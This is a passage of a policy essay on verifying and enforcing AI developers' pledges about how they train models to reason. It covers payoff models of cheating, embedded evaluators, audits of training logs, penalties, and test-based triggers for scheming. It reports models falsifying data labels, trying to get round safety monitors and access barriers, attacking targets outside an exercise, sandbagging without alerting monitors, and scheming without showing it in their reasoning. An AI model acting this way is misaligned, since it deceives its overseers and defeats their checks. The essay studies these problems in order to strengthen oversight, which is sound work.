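Nobody was trying to hide these errors, so a deliberate breach could plausibly go unnoticed for at least as long. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, which did not rely much on readable reasoning in its risk assessments and had not made protecting it a top priority. A company bound by a pledge would have more reason to look for such errors.

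A company that cheats can also claim it made a mistake, and the record of real mistakes makes the claim believable. Evaluators would have to look at who changed the training code, what instructions they had, and whether the company fixed the fault once it knew. Both companies disclosed their errors voluntarily. A pledge that treated every accident as defection would discourage such disclosures, so under the sample pledge companies instead report accidents within 14 days of discovering them.

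### The longest delay that still deters cheating

Suppose that time passes in rounds. While everyone complies, each signatory earns R per round. A cheat earns a larger amount, T, until the others find out. After that, cooperation ends and it earns P, which is less than R. A payoff that arrives one round later is worth only d times as much, where d, the discount factor, is less than 1. It reflects impatience and the chance that the arrangement will end for some unrelated reason. If discovery takes L rounds:

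- Complying indefinitely is worth R/(1 − d).
- Cheating is worth T(1 − dᴸ)/(1 − d) before discovery plus Pdᴸ/(1 − d) afterwards.

Multiplying both by (1 − d) shows that complying pays at least as well when R ≥ T(1 − dᴸ) + Pdᴸ. This rearranges to:

dᴸ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The left side shrinks as the delay grows. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right side is 0.5. If d is 0.9, the left side is 0.53 after six rounds and 0.48 after seven, so six rounds is the longest delay that still deters cheating. If d is 0.8, the limit is three rounds.

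How long detection can take and still deter cheating depends on the payoff from cheating. In the earlier example where holdouts also gain, a secret breach raises a developer's payoff from 4.5 to 7. If discovery then reduces it to 0 and the discount factor is 0.9, cheating is worthwhile only if it goes unnoticed for more than nine rounds. In the stag hunt, cheating has a lower payoff than complying even before discovery, so no delay makes it worthwhile.

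Inspectors can deter cheating even if they don't find every breach on schedule. Under the first set of payoffs, if they have the same chance of catching a cheater at the end of each round, that chance has to be at least one in nine when the discount factor is 0.9, and at least one in four when it is 0.8.

Whether six rounds is a long time depends on the length of a round. If a round is the time between model releases, OpenAI's accidental breach lasted at least four rounds on the Instant line alone. That exceeds the limit for the less patient signatory but not for the more patient one.

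If a round is a month, the more patient signatory can tolerate a delay of six months. But companies presumably care how far the technology moves in that time, and it now moves faster. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's recent progress is about twice as fast as its progress between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. If a month now brings as much change as two months used to, the monthly discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.81, and the tolerable delay from six months to three.

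The sample pledge would fail this test. Its evaluators report every six months, a company found in breach then has 60 days to correct it, and a rival must give 30 days' notice before suspending its own duties. A company that started cheating just after one report could therefore have about nine months before its rivals responded. Monthly reports and a 30-day correction period would cut that to about three months.

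The condition also assumes that a defector loses out once it is discovered. By then, it might have built a lead its rivals could not close, and it would keep earning 5 per round whatever they did. With a discount factor of 0.9, a 10% chance of such a lead before discovery lowers the longest tolerable delay from six rounds to five, and a 25% chance lowers it to three. At 50%, even a delay of one round is too long.

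Skipping a practice that requires little computing is unlikely to produce a decisive lead, since a 10% saving in computing is worth perhaps 15 to 30 days of progress. Secretly switching to hidden reasoning might produce one if it were much more efficient and the resulting model helped to build a better successor. Discovery may also come too late to undo the damage. Redwood Research points out that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the output of older ones, so a model that had learned to conceal its aims could pass this behavior on to later models.

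### Evaluators inside the company

In September, Amodei described embedding evaluators in AI companies as the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. The evaluators would check that a company follows its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. He cited banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

On 18 September, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. In October, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) added that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access, that the nonprofit SecureBio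 was also an evaluator, and that Anthropic was in early talks with Hugging Face.

The six people METR sent to Anthropic received company equipment and can use internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions. For its November report, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had required redactions and whether any finding depended on the redacted material.

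That assessment gives some idea of how quickly evaluators can work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time evaluators were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. METR published a week later, so the whole process took about twelve weeks, close to the three-month limit calculated above. A team already in place and looking for one specific breach should be faster.

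METR also used its access to find a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the private version of the company's August report, in which Anthropic found it plausible that AI had more than doubled the speed of its research. The public version had put the effect at less than double. The difference was one of emphasis and not a breach, but a pledge needs people who can compare a company's public statements with its internal documents.

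Altman promised to match Anthropic's employee-level access, but OpenAI's version is narrower. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four outside groups. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive than his promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad the pilot exists but agrees it falls short. He also notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

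Access terms differ from group to group. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not "employee-like". For six weeks from early December, its staff can study OpenAI's internal alignment tests, a large number of transcripts and the unedited reasoning of a few models. OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, but nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A breach involving an unreleased model could therefore stay secret from rivals until its release. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, not to other signatories.

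Apollo's assignment is more useful for checking a training pledge. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will spend four months on four questions, starting with whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' control. OpenAI has agreed to provide training data, intermediate versions of models and records of changes made during training. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. The fourth group, Goodfire, will study the internal workings of models mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

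Evaluators who can read the training code and question the people who wrote it could discover that a company was grading reasoning, rewarding brevity or ignoring its own stated policy. But they would struggle to find a training run nobody had told them about. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

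### Reading the training records

A breach of the no-grading rule leaves traces in the records of what the grader received. Redwood Research estimates that someone inspecting 100 random examples would probably have caught Anthropic's 8% error, if they knew that exposed reasoning was a fault. The table applies the same arithmetic to the other errors, assuming the inspector recognises any affected episode.

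| Share of episodes affected | Chance that 100 random episodes include one | Episodes needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (Anthropic's larger error) | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1.5% (OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 78% | 199 |
| 0.01% (upper limit for Anthropic's smaller error) | 1% | About 30,000 |

The sample has to cover every kind of task. Anthropic traced its larger error to office work, tasks that use a computer's graphical interface, and a few science and engineering exercises, so an inspector who read only coding episodes would have missed it.

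A more direct test is to take recorded episodes, change only the written reasoning, and calculate the rewards again. If a reward changes by more than random variation explains, it depends on the reasoning. The test would also reveal a reward for brevity if some of the changes altered the reasoning's length. A program could run it on far more episodes than a person could read. Redwood Research guesses that noticing the larger error would have taken a few hours, and that a fairly reliable process for catching such faults before training would have taken a couple of weeks' work, an amount a signatory could hardly object to.

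Both methods assume that the records are genuine and complete. A developer could make later editing detectable by sending evaluators a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's logs, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The developer could still leave an entire run out of the logs. Evaluators could check for this by comparing the total computation performed by the company's chips with the total for all the runs it declared.

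These checks don't detect indirect pressure on a model's reasoning, such as the effect of training its answers. Redwood Research finds it very plausible that such effects matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI. The sample pledge permits this indirect pressure, so a developer could pass every inspection and still produce a model whose reasoning is hard to trust.

### Outside audits, whistleblowers and hardware

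Auditors who work outside the company see only what it chooses to give them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. This shows that four rivals will accept the same outside examiner. Such an audit can detect a model that behaves badly or whose reasoning is unreadable, but it may not establish which training choice was responsible.

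A document review is even weaker. When Redwood Research first examined OpenAI's account of its accidental grading, it had trouble evaluating key claims because crucial information was missing. OpenAI answered Redwood's most important questions but withheld the scale of the training, which is commercially sensitive. Without it, Redwood could not judge how much harm a weak training pressure could do. Redwood found OpenAI's conclusion reasonable if readers assume that the undisclosed facts support it, but "absolutely not convincing" if they assume that the company reports selectively. Rivals in a race have good reason to assume selective reporting. METR has also conceded that its methods in an earlier review of Anthropic would not have withstood a developer trying to game them.

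Whistleblowers can reveal what the other methods miss, such as an undeclared training run, doctored logs or an instruction to call a deliberate change a mistake. They can't report an accident that nobody has noticed. In its August study, IFP recommended that Congress pass whistleblower protections as part of a law on automated AI research. Until such protections exist, an employee who reports a breach of a voluntary pledge takes a considerable personal risk, and the breach may not even be illegal. There may also be fewer potential whistleblowers in future, because AI systems are taking over more of the development work and fewer people will know what a given piece of training code does.

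The new evaluation agreements affect this channel too. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Rivals would then know that a question remained open.

Hardware checks are the least developed option. Scher and colleagues want chips to have tamper-resistant mechanisms that can distinguish training from ordinary use. Until those exist, they expect inspectors to need continuing physical access. IFP proposes a government and industry consortium to build verification technology, with shared test equipment, prize competitions and a fully verifiable data centre. None of this exists yet, and it would mostly help establish how much training a company does and where, which matters more for a pledge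 to slow down than for a pledge about what training rewards.

### False alarms and trade secrets

A faster or more sensitive test will usually flag more honest companies as cheats. Suppose that one signatory in 20 is cheating at any time, and a test flags 80% of cheats but also 5% of honest companies. In 2,000 tests, it would flag cheats 80 times and honest companies 95 times, so more than half of its flags would be false. Even if nobody cheated, five signatories each tested twice a year would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm annually.

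GPT-6 Astra could have caused such an alarm. It became less monitorable, and a rival might have blamed grading, but OpenAI attributes most of the loss to shorter reasoning. A pledge could therefore treat a model's behaviour only as a reason to inspect, and count a breach as proven only when evaluators find it in the code or logs. The inspection adds to the delay, but much less if the evaluators already have access to those records.

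Companies also fear that inspection will reveal their methods to competitors. Anthropic redacted METR's report for this reason, and Scher and colleagues list leaks among the drawbacks of verifying their treaty. This should be less of a problem for a pledge on grading. Evaluators have to discuss a company's best techniques to explain why its research has sped up, but they can report in one sentence that no reward in a given run depended on written reasoning. The program that alters the reasoning and recalculates the rewards could run on the developer's own machines and give evaluators only the number of rewards that changed.

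A shared evaluator could give every signatory the same short finding, and METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Each company would then worry about what its evaluators might tell the other. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes the usual protections, which are rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. These would probably be enough for a pledge on grading. A pledge to keep reasoning in ordinary language might need more, because evaluators would still remember a valuable design after a cooling-off period of a few months.

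## Would threatening to drop safety practices deter cheating?

Agreements between rivals usually rest on reciprocity, in which each party keeps its promise because the others will stop keeping theirs if it doesn't. The sample pledge works this way, since a signatory may suspend its duties once evaluators confirm that another has committed a breach and failed to correct it. In the flat-cost version of the five-developer example, a developer that cheats secretly gets 4 units a round instead of 2. If its rivals find out and all drop the safety practice too, every developer gets 0.

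People do retaliate against unsafe behavior by behaving unsafely themselves. To interpret their race experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model with four strategies, two of which copy the opponent's last move. Under strong competition between strategies, the most successful strategy started with an unsafe move and then copied the opponent when the maximum risk was 60%, but started with a safe move and then copied when it was 90%. However, an unsafe move in that race endangered only the player who made it, whereas a developer that drops an anti-scheming practice to punish a rival endangers itself and everyone else.

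### Punishing everyone at once

In the earlier illustration of how risks combine, the chance of a disaster is 4.9% when all five developers comply and 13.5% when one cheats. If the other four then stop complying too, it rises to 41%. Their retaliation adds about three times as much risk as the original cheating. Some of that risk could outlast the dispute, because a model trained during the suspension keeps what it learned.

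The cheat may also care less about the danger than its rivals do. In the version of the example where holdouts win customers, suppose one developer values each adoption at 0.1 units instead of 1. It gets 0 from full compliance, because its benefit of 0.5 only covers the direct cost of 0.5. It gets 3.4 by cheating and 0 if everyone drops the practice. Even after discovery, it is no worse off than if it had complied all along, so it gains by signing and cheating for as long as it can.

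Rivals won't believe a developer's threat to drop a safety practice if the developer thinks the practice is worth keeping whatever others do. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators unilaterally, so a rival that refused to admit any would have little reason to expect Anthropic to remove its own in response.

### Would they rather forgive?

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* analyzes when the threat of a race can keep two firms to a safe pace. In its model, a disaster ends both firms' profits, and the risk begins once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research.

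Suppose, for illustration, that firms discount future profits at 30% a year. Racing raises a firm's own profits by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%, and safety research advances half as fast as a racing firm. If the risk is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety, the model's formulas give cutoffs at 5% and 10% a year:

- Below 5%, the firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so no threat can sustain restraint.
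- Between 5% and 10%, racing is a believable response to a rival that races. Fear of it can hold both firms to the safe pace if each learns of a breach quickly enough.
- Above 10%, a threat to race forever is no longer believable, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival kept racing. But the firms don't need the threat, since each does best at the safe pace as long as the other keeps to it.

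The threat to drop safety practices therefore matters only in the middle range, where both firms prefer pacing to racing. If the firms could talk after a breach, both would gain by agreeing to call off the punishment.

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that such a threat is implausible. If everyone would rather forgive cheating than punish it, a party that foresees this has little to fear if it cheats. They call an agreement weakly renegotiation-proof if it never leads to a phase that all parties like less than another phase of the same agreement. An agreement that punishes cheating with permanent mutual defection fails this test, because everyone would prefer to resume cooperating.

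In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, a punishment can deter cheating without giving the victim a reason to forgive early. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if neither does, while a lone cheat gets 3 and its victim gets −1. After a breach, the cheat has to cooperate for a while as the victim defects. The victim then gets 3 a round, more than the 2 it would get by forgiving. The cheat accepts −1 because refusing only restarts the punishment. One round of punishment is enough if players value a payoff next round at least a third as much as the same payoff today. Permanent retaliation would require at least as much patience.

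This remedy doesn't work for the five developers. With the flat cost, if the cheat resumes the practice while the other four take a break, each of the four gets 1 unit, compared with 2 if they forgive the cheat. Taking turns doesn't help either, because each time one of the four stops, it saves 3 units but the four together lose 4 units of safety. They would do better to readmit the cheat at once.

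Farrell and Maskin doubt that their definitions suit games with more than two players, since a smaller group could make a side deal. Even between two firms, the prospect of forgiveness can rule out very unequal deals. In their model of price competition, a deal to share the full monopoly profit holds only if each firm gets at least about 32% of it.

### When stopping still makes sense

The threat is more believable when the practice is expensive and does little for the company that adopts it. In the version where holdouts win customers, a developer that keeps complying alongside one cheat gets 2.75, while the cheat gets 7. If the developer suspends its own duties, both get 5.25. But the other three compliant developers have the same incentive, and if all four suspend their duties, everyone gets 0, so the four would have been better off tolerating the cheat.

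An escape clause can protect a careful developer even if it deters nobody. Lawfare cites Anthropic's warning that slowing down could make the world more dangerous if the most careless developers used the time to catch up. By that reasoning, a developer should not let a less careful cheat overtake it. But Lawfare also points out that each lab may believe it is the careful one.

A narrower clause would do less damage. The sample pledge could let signatories suspend only the ban on rewarding shorter reasoning, which is probably the rule a developer gains most by breaking. The rule against penalising a model for writing about cheating could stay in force whatever a rival does, because following it is a small burden.

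### Slowing the cheat instead

A developer could also keep its own safety practices and punish a rival that cheats by slowing it down. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, model this as a race between two companies. When one skips precautions, the safe company can slow it down from the next round on, but doing so also slows the safe company somewhat. They suggest companies could do this by reporting misconduct to the authorities and the media, or by refusing to share and collaborate.

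In the short races where copying a rival's last move had failed, punishing an unsafe rival by slowing it down improved safety, even when the punisher lost as much speed as its target. But companies that stayed safe and left the punishing to others did as well as the punishers, and once they had replaced the punishers, unsafe companies could return.

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, add a promise to this model. Before each race, two companies can agree to take precautions, and the agreement holds only if both accept. Each company follows one of five strategies:

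- Promise, keep the promise, and punish a partner that breaks it.
- Promise and keep the promise, but never punish.
- Promise and cheat.
- Refuse to promise, but take precautions anyway.
- Refuse to promise and skip precautions.

Companies using either of the first two strategies skip precautions when their rival refuses to promise. In the main results, skipping precautions makes a company 1.5 times as fast. Precautions cost 1 unit a round, the companies share 4 units of income a round, and the winner of a race of about 100 rounds gets 10,000. Punishment cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. It also cuts the punisher's speed from 1 to 0.7 if the burden of punishing is light, or to 0 if it is heavy. If a disaster happens, a winner that skipped precautions loses everything it has earned. The table shows what tends to prevail as companies in a population of 100 imitate those that earn more.

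| Chance of disaster if a company skips precautions | No sanctions | Sanctions for all unsafe companies | Sanctions only for broken promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Often safe if punishing is cheap | Unsafe, without a promise |
| 33% to 78% | Unsafe | Often unsafe if punishing is expensive | Mostly safe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Safe |

Below 33%, the companies earn more on average by taking the risk, so Han and colleagues count blanket sanctions there as over-regulation. Voluntary promises avoid over-regulation because nobody punishes a company that openly refuses to promise. Between 33% and 78%, promises work better than no sanctions, and better than blanket sanctions when punishing is expensive. Companies don't gain by refusing to promise in this range, because those that would have been safe under an agreement race against one that refuses. Some cheats survived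 when punishing was expensive. Results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing.

These findings come from a model of 100 companies imitating each other over many races, so they are weak evidence about five AI developers that may run only one. The model also detects every breach by the next round and lets sanctions cut a company's speed by two-thirds, which few real sanctions could do. The case for leaving alone companies that openly take risks is the least transferable, since a disaster in the model harms only the company that took the risk. The comparison of incentives does carry over. A developer can make its own precautions conditional before an agreement starts, then rely on penalties aimed at the cheat once the agreement is in force.

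### Who would impose a targeted penalty?

A financial penalty is the easiest way to punish a cheat without hurting anyone else. Each signatory could leave a deposit with a third party, which would divide it among the others if evaluators confirmed a deliberate breach. Compliant developers would lose nothing by punishing the cheat, and they would not want to forgive the breach because they would give up their share. They would also have a reason to press for a guilty verdict, so the decision should stay with the evaluators. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) models a related scheme in which players pay a fixed cost to join an agreement run by a third party, which can reward compliance as well as punish breaches.

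If a breach saved a company $100 million and evaluators had a one in four chance of catching it, the deposit would have to exceed $400 million to deter it. Anthropic could afford that more easily than a small developer. No plausible deposit would deter a company that expected cheating to give it a decisive lead.

Penalties could instead grow with each defection. A worked example in *From Firms to Computation* (2025) penalises only the defector, in proportion to its past defections, until it can no longer gain by defecting. In the flat-cost example, where defecting gains 2 units a round, a penalty of 0.75 per past defection would reach 2.25 after the third, exceeding the gain. Small early penalties allow for mistakes, but they would be too lenient if one secret training run could do serious harm.

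Other signatories could exclude the cheating developer from joint research, but they would lose its contributions. If they withheld safety methods, they would make its models more dangerous, which is the same mistake as dropping their own safety practices. They should withhold only what helps the developer work faster or earn more. Computing access fits that description better, but chip makers and cloud companies control most of that access, and they would lose a large customer by cutting the developer off.

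Evaluators can easily publicize a finding, but the effect depends on how others react. OpenAI released Astra despite heavy criticism of the model's loss of monitorability. Audiences may also distrust what they hear. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he said that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity this decade. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) treats such warnings as part of Anthropic's marketing. An evaluator's finding that a company broke a specific rule would be harder to dismiss as marketing.

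Staff who resign over a breach could do more harm to a cheating developer than rivals dropping their safety practices would, since rivals can hire the people who leave. Those employees would lose their salaries and perhaps unvested shares. The people most willing to leave are probably those who care most about safety, so the developer could also end up with fewer internal critics.

Some senior people might be influential enough to prevent a breach without leaving. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories of the July letter on pacing included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, as well as Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. Axios quotes another signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, as saying "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". But signing a letter that asks for government help is very different from refusing to work on a particular training run.

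Customers seem to be the least reliable punishers. A developer that cheats may have a better or cheaper product as a result, and a business that refuses to buy it puts itself at a disadvantage to competitors that keep using it. A government would be in a stronger position because it could make compliance a condition of its contracts, and it buys enough that it would not have to wait for other customers to join in.

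## Could evidence of scheming put an agreement into force?

Developers that disagree about how dangerous scheming is today may still agree on what finding would change their minds. An evidence trigger lets them sign an agreement now and take on duties only if that finding appears.

In the flat-cost version of the five-developer example, a practice costs each developer 3 units. Full adoption is worth 5 to a developer that takes scheming seriously but only 2.5 to one that considers it a minor problem, so the doubter won't sign. But if the doubter accepts that a certain test result would raise its estimate to 5, it can sign an agreement that takes effect only if that result occurs. It loses nothing if the result never comes and gains 2 if it does. The doubter and a worried rival can both sign even if the doubter puts the chance of that result at 5% and the rival puts it at 60%.

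Such an agreement works only if the finding would change the doubter's mind. A developer that still valued full adoption at 2.5 would lose 0.5 by complying, so it would have a reason to dispute the evidence. The agreement also works best if developers make it early, before anyone knows whose model will produce the result, because once a model has failed, its developer has the most to lose by agreeing that the failure matters.

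### What would count as evidence?

One possible trigger is a measured rate of covert action. OpenAI defines covert action as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task, and has used it as a proxy for scheming. Signatories might agree that their duties begin once any of their models acts covertly in more than 1% of runs of a named test.

Developers could instead have the agreement take effect only after a confirmed incident in real use, such as a model hiding a security breach from its developer. An incident is harder to explain away than a percentage from a test, and the people it harms can report it themselves, but the agreement would come too late to prevent that harm.

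The strictest option is for the duties to take effect unless every developer can make a convincing safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that its models will not cause a catastrophe. Anthropic recommends a standard like this for the whole industry. The evidence could include internal restrictions and code review, monitoring, tests showing that a model can't carry out sabotage unnoticed, and signs that it has no tendency to deceive. At first, the safety case could be simple and rely mostly on what the model can't do.

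Under this option, missing evidence counts against the developer. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, which lists its findings on each model, reports that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A missing result can't set off a trigger based on rates, but it could mean that a safety case fails. The drawback is that someone has to decide whether the safety case is convincing. After several security incidents in 2026, Anthropic began to rate the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", and developers could argue for years about whether a "low" rating is enough to pass.

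### What do current tests show?

The most detailed recent figures come from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. The table compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. All but the last test put models in deliberately difficult situations, so their rates do not describe everyday use. The last test is a simulated replay of past coding tasks inside OpenAI.

| What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
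|---|---|---|
| Falsifying data labels (Apollo's test) | 36% | 0.17% |
| Trying to get round a safety monitor's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Looking for a way past a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Causing unintended harm in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Attacking a planted shortcut in a very hard security task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Serious misbehaviour in simulated internal coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

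Only the first row measures deception directly. The others mostly measure disobedience or carelessness, which a model can show without hiding anything. If the trigger were 1%, Astra would be well below it on Apollo's test and far above it on the test with warnings, so the choice of test would decide whether the agreement took effect.

Small changes to a test can also affect its results. In simulated security exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. The amount of reasoning may also matter. Sol's 55.4% in the table comes from its maximum reasoning setting, while OpenAI reported 48% in its launch announcement for what appears to be the same test.

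Averaging makes the result even easier to steer. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* averages the rate of covert action across 24 test environments to get its overall figure. If a model averaged 2% across 24 environments, adding another 24 in which it never acted covertly would lower the figure to 1% without any change to the model.

### Why a low rate may mean little

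Apollo gave little weight to Astra's low rates, partly because the model so often wrote that it was in a test. Transformer, an AI news site, points out that Astra puts less of its thinking into words than earlier models, so its true awareness may be higher than the measured rate. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 also did not always verbalise its awareness of being evaluated. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it was withholding full results from one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had recognised all three scenarios so often.

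Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look safer than it is. If Astra attacked targets in the British exercises only because it had worked out that they were fake, the 12% would overstate the danger. When Apollo tested GPT-5, it found no consistent link between awareness and deception within individual environments. When OpenAI excluded the simulated coding tasks in which either model voiced awareness, Astra still drew about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Voiced awareness therefore probably doesn't explain all of Astra's improvement, though this comparison can't rule out an effect of unvoiced awareness.

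A skilled schemer is a harder problem, because it might leave no evidence. *SchemeArena* (2026), a set of stress tests for AI agents, found cases in every set-up where a model schemed in its actions but not in its written reasoning. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on purpose, the model seemed able to do so without alerting monitors designed to catch it. *SchemeArena* also found cases where a model reasoned about scheming but didn't do it, and an agreement would have to specify whether those count.

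Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a new model is a schemer. An honest model passes their test 99% of the time, and a schemer that is good at hiding passes 95% of the time. A failed test raises the chance that the model is a schemer to 36%, while a pass lowers it only to 9.6%. A failed test can therefore be a good reason to start an agreement, but a pass is a poor reason to end one.

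### Who would report a failure?

A developer that finds scheming in its own model would have to tell its rivals, take on a costly practice and face bad publicity. It could most easily avoid this by not looking very hard. At the rate Astra falsified labels, a test of only 100 runs would have had about a 16% chance of catching a single case. Outside testers don't solve this problem if they have little time. Apollo had three days with Astra and could read its reasoning on only two of them.

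Alaga and Schuett warn that developers may train models to pass particular tests, and suggest keeping some test questions private. They add that a leading developer might be tempted to raise a false alarm and trigger a pause to delay its competitors, while a trailing one might do so to catch up. An agreement should therefore require an outside evaluator to repeat any result before duties begin, whether or not the developer that reported it wants those duties to begin.

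### Thresholds that move

Even an honest developer may rewrite a threshold as it gets closer. Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research, which helps determine when two of its clauses about competitors apply, in April 2026 and again in July. The July revision clarified what happens if AI progress would have slowed to half its old pace, but AI tools keep it at the old pace. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI's help, but Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold because the overall pace has not increased.

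This is a reasonable choice, since the company wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement. But a rival whose own duties depended on the threshold would have seen Anthropic rule out one way of crossing it, then announce four months later that it had been crossed. Anthropic had changed its thresholds before. In October 2024, it turned its threshold for models that can copy themselves and adapt without human help into a "checkpoint" that prompts further testing, because it had decided that those abilities did not yet require stronger safeguards. In March 2025, it split its threshold for AI research into two levels.

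A standard can also drift without anyone editing it if testers compare each model with the one before. In July 2026, Apollo Research reported no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models Apollo compared it with. Testers could report the same finding for every new model even if each were slightly riskier than the last.

Developers could fix a definition of scheming for 12 months and let only the evaluators change it. They shouldn't keep the same test for that long, because models may learn to recognise it. It would be better to agree on what behaviour counts as scheming and who chooses the tests, then let the evaluators replace tests as they become less effective.

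### Do people cooperate when they don't know where the danger begins?

Economists have studied a similar problem in climate negotiations, where countries fear a tipping point but don't know where it lies. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) had 500 students play a game in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each group member. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15. Students first proposed a group target and made a nonbinding pledge, then bought their chips.

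The experiment had five versions, with ten groups in each. In one version, everyone knew that the threshold was 150 chips. In the other four, the threshold was equally likely to fall anywhere in a range centred on 150, and the computer drew it only after the students had bought their chips.

| Threshold | Groups that bought enough to be certain of safety | Students who bought at least what they had pledged |
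|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None | 18% |

In the 145–155 version, the other six groups still had at least a 30% chance of escaping the loss, but no group escaped it in the 140–160 version.

The sudden drop is what we would expect from self-interested players. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after subtracting the €0.05 the buyer gets back. When the threshold lies within a range of 10 chips, each extra chip inside that range cuts the chance of losing €15 by ten percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to the buyer. When the range is 20 chips wide, the same chip is worth only €0.75 to the buyer, though it saves the group €7.50. The incentive to buy disappears once the range is wider than about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg add that earlier research found no such effect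 from uncertainty about how bad a catastrophe would be.

A late warning can help if it is precise. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports an experiment in which 240 people played a ten-round game in groups of six. Each player started with $40 and lost 90% of what remained if the group contributed too little. Some groups knew that they needed to contribute $120. The rest knew only that the amount was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, two-thirds of those groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

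| What the group knew | Groups that contributed at least $120 |
|---|---|
| $120 from the start | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 30% |
| Narrowed halfway to $84–$156 | 40% |
| Narrowed halfway to $108–$132 | 70% |

The difference between 30% and 70% was not statistically significant, with only ten groups in each condition, but the precise warning did significantly raise contributions in the second half. Only two of the ten groups that got this warning gave the $132 that would have made them certain of safety.

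These results carry over to AI only in part. The threshold in the games marks where disaster begins, but an evidence trigger marks only where duties begin, so developers can set it at exactly 1% without knowing what rate of covert action is dangerous. A precise trigger alone, however, would not make developers cooperate as the groups that knew the threshold did. Those students cooperated because falling short of 150 chips was certain to cost them €15, whereas a developer that ignored a 1% trigger might suffer nothing. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when a tipping point is very uncertain, fear of it isn't enough, and the parties need another way to enforce cooperation. For the same reason, an agreement with an evidence trigger needs penalties for developers that ignore it.

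The players also all knew that the catastrophe was real and how much of their money they would lose to it. Developers disagree about whether scheming is a real danger and how much harm it would do. Early warnings would also have to be much more precise, given that Astra's rate of scheming in the British exercises fell from 12% to 0.4% when its instructions were changed.

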